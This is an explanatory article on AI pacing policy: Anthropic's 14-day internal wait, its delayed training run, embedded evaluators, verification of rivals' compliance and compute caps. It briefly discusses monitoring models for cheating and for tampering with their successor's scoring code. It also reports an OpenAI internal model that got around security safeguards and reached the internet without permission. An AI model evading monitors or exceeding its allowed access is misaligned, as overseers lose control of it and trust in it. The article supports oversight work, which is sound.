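Anthropic's evaluators have less power than bank examiners because they are there by the company's consent. Amodei wants Congress to make such access compulsory and to let the government block internal training or use as well as public releases. He wants a defined procedure for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Critics saw the June order against his company's models in roughly those terms. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,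 Part 2”* (2026) he doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

### Fourteen days before a model joins the research

After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

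This is staged release within the company. Anthropic's safety staff get a model before the researchers who would use it to build the next one. The safety staff need a task as definite as that of Glasswing's partners, because leaving a model idle for two weeks does not make it safer.

The safety staff should start by giving the model realistic research tasks, with the tools and permissions it would have in actual use, and looking for cheating, hidden work and attempts to get around restrictions. They should also test the monitors. For example, they could have the model try to change the code that scores its successor, then see whether an alarm goes off and how long a person takes to respond.

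The company should also check the model's access, especially whether it can start a large training run or edit its own logs. It should confirm that it could undo the model's work if it found a fault a month later, which requires a record of the data and code the model produced and an older version that staff have tried restoring.

These limits matter little if the research starts on day 15 regardless of what the tests find. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A developer could avoid this by writing down in advance which tests a model must pass and who can extend the wait, preferably with an embedded evaluator's agreement. Anthropic has held a model back for longer, limiting staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week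 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Anthropic's two-week wait may be too short. The company's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that appeared later in ordinary use. Two weeks of real use by safety researchers should catch more of this behaviour, but some problems might appear only in long projects or when hundreds of copies work together. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. Amodei says the company may lengthen its own wait over time.

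Whoever writes a rule of this kind also has to decide which models it covers and when the waiting period starts. If the rule applies only to big advances, a developer could avoid the wait by making many small ones. If the waiting period starts when training ends, the developer could use a nearly finished version before then.

### How much a wait slows research

A 14-day wait doesn't cost a company 14 days of progress, because its researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model lets them work *g* times as fast as the old one did. After a wait of *w* days, the company is behind where it would have been by

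*w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days, measured at the new, faster pace.

| New model's effect on the pace of research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A company that limits how it uses its own models gives up some research speed with every new model. It gives up the most with the models that would speed up research most, which is when slowing down is most useful. A single delay to one training run happens only once, and it isn't longer for models that would speed up research more.

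The AI Futures Project used a much more detailed model to estimate how far waiting periods would push back two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These are Lifland's median estimates.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
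|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps it in place throughout the period of rapid progress. The medians come from very wide ranges, so the difference between 3.5 and 5 months, for example, means little.

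### What the delayed training run achieved

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly low.

The estimate is so low mainly because it assumes research continues. While the big run waits, researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the run starts six weeks late but should go better. Stopping the research as well would have a larger effect.

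By contrast, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was thinking about Anthropic's position in the race, while the AI Futures Project was estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive. Both judgements can be right, since a six-week delay can use up half of a company's three-month lead without making the world much safer.

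Postponing dangerous capabilities was only one reason Anthropic delayed the run. The company said it also wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. If their work makes the next model noticeably safer, the delay was worth much more than three days. They fixed 18,000 security issues, which is some evidence of useful work, but the count doesn't show how many were serious. Outsiders will be better able to judge if the embedded evaluators report what changed between November and January.

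Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time developers need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

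Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to competitors that want to hire the same people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this happens, but points out that a leading company also pushes its competitors to build powerful AI faster. He thinks the standards that spread this way are still "woefully inadequate".

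### What the companies' own staff asked for

Many people inside these companies had already said they didn't want to slow down alone. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Amodei and two of his co-founders. More than 1,300 people had signed by early August.

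They wrote that their companies were close to automating AI research, and that models' capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

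The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. The Decoder reports that the signatories disagree with one another. Someone who wants a treaty next year could sign it, and so could someone who only wants the option in case things go badly.

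The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to turn the request into policy. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize the letter for giving no specific evidence for its claims. They still think the risks are serious enough to prepare for, and make 23 recommendations that they expect to be worthwhile even if AI research never becomes fully automated.

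Under the proposal, pacing is a conditional rule. The government first specifies which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company passes that level, the government encourages it to move chips and staff to safety research and defences, or to getting existing AI to more users. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. People who expect very different speeds of progress can agree to the rule in advance, because a sceptic who thinks no company will ever reach that level gives up nothing by accepting it.

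Fist and colleagues mostly recommend that developers disclose more about internal deployment. They want companies to voluntarily publish how much research they delegate to AI, how often people review it, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and they want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to explain how they decide on internal use, report regularly to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from it, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Another bill would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research.

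Someone with the right expertise has to read these reports. Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the government's AI testing office, to have at least $84 million a year, up from less than $10 million in May, and to place its own staff inside frontier companies. Embedding staff this way would be closer to bank supervision than Anthropic's arrangement is. They also want the government to agree on standards for protecting model weights and test them in its own facility.

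### Checking that a rival has stopped

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they could sign limits without trusting each other much. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, which covers acres and uses as much power as a city. But the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and satellite images can't show which they are doing.

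If two developers make an unverified agreement to hold back and one carries on in secret, it gains a bigger lead than it could have won in an open race. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

How easily a company could cheat depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier training run needs 20,000 chips for 90 days, and inspectors can account for all but 1,000 of a company's chips. A run hidden on those 1,000 chips would take 1,800 days, or almost five years, and the result would be useless by then. But an experiment that needs 200 chips for two days would be very easy to hide.

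Large training runs are therefore the easiest to check, as long as inspectors know where the chips are. But small experiments add up to better methods. If those methods cut the computing needed to train a frontier model to a tenth, the hidden run would take 180 days, and inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip.

A waiting period is harder to verify from outside than a ban on large runs, because it restricts what a model works on. Satellites and electricity meters can't show whether an agent is fixing a customer's website or improving the next model. Someone has to read the company's logs and be confident that the company isn't hiding others. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and he seems clearly right about waiting periods.

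Arms control also has a precedent for this. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. They didn't need to see how the missiles worked. An inspector at an AI company would have to look much more closely, and the company would worry about revealing its methods.

Six of the 23 recommendations address this problem. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry to develop verification equipment and coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre. They also propose shared hardware for testing the equipment, prizes, and research programmes at two federal agencies. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' computing without their cooperation. Two further recommendations are that the US prepare verification measures with China and that national AI institutes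 work together on the technology.

Employees can also reveal cheating. Hiding a large project means keeping hundreds of people quiet, and Fist and colleagues support a bill to protect those who report dangerous work. This safeguard will weaken as agents take over the research, because a secret project will involve fewer people who might report it.

### A limit on safeguards or on computing power

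Amodei discusses two ways the government could slow development: capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, or blocking new models that lack adequate safeguards. He is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. A company that finds a better way to monitor its agents could move ahead sooner, whereas it would gain nothing under a cap.

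Lifland prefers capping the number of chips used for research to blocking models, because blocking a model requires somebody to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and he doesn't think anyone can yet do that reliably. Counting chips is simpler, and two rivals can both check the number, which helps with the verification problem. But a cap would still require a way to tell research from other work done on the same chips. It would also slow a careful company as much as a careless one unless it made an exception for safety research, and then people would argue about what counts as safety research.

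### Who gains when one company slows down

The obvious objection to all of Anthropic's unilateral measures is that another developer will move ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading developers increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead China by more than 6 to 12 months. A 14-day wait would hardly affect a lead of that size, but a few 90-day waits could use up most of it if each new model doubled the pace of research.

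This argument is strong against long waits by one company but weaker against short ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't expect the company to fall far behind. Amodei also argues that America can protect its lead in other ways, mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

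Some of Anthropic's critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that a two-week wait is too small a concession from a leading AI company. More than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and some of them say it has pushed the industry closer to self-improvement.

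Another objection is that the leading companies will write rules that protect them from competition. Evaluators, audits and well-guarded data centres are expensive, and a trillion-dollar company can afford them more easily than a start-up can. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

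The details of his proposal partly answer this. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be unaffected. A waiting period that binds only the leaders helps smaller rivals catch up. He also opposes letting a federal law override stronger state laws or shield companies from lawsuits just because they complied with it. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably have asked for both protections.

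Thresholds are more of a problem, because a company that reaches the frontier two years from now would need safeguards that took Anthropic years and hundreds of engineers to build. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid handicapping cautious companies or concentrating power in a few of them. They also worry about a growing gap between the models a company uses itself and the ones everybody else can buy. Anthropic's current rules could widen that gap. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve, with no fixed end date, while its own researchers may have to wait only 14 days.

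### What others have adopted

OpenAI has taken the most similar step. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new level. They suggested tracking progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it doesn't show how a model will use its abilities.

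Other AI companies have shown more agreement than action. Parekh writes that Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, all endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours. Jensen Huang disagreed; his company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that a slowdown might leave idle. The day before the second essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a jump in the abilities of its Gemini models.

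Parekh says that the American government first dismissed the September essay as a hoax, but a later White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedding evaluators. The White House also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries would need some such channel before they could agree to limit research, though the hotline itself sets no limits.

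At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a compulsory waiting period. Democrats had just won control of the House, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Until a law passes, Anthropic can shorten its own 14-day waiting period at any time, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments.
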